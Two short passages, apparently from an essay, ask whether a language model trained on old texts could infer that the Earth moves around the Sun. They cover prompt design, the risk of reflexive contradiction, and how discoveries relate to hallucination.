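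The prompt would also have to elicit the model's best estimate instead of the usual opinion. A prompt such as "A century later, better instruments proved that the Earth" might do this. The corpus has no texts from the future, but it may have texts about older mistakes, such as explorers' reports that corrected ancient maps. From these, a model could learn that such sentences usually end by correcting earlier writers. But that pattern alone could also lead it to contradict the common view when that view is right. Researchers could check for this by comparing its answer with that of a second model, trained on star tables without the yearly shift.

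If there were no dissenters, the model would have to give a high probability to a claim that appears nowhere in its training text. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) points out that discoveries are by definition missing from that text, and argues that they can't be fully separated from hallucinations. "The Earth moves around the Sun" would be one of a huge number of sentences that nobody had written, most of them false. The model could pick it out only by using records that this sentence explains and the others don't.
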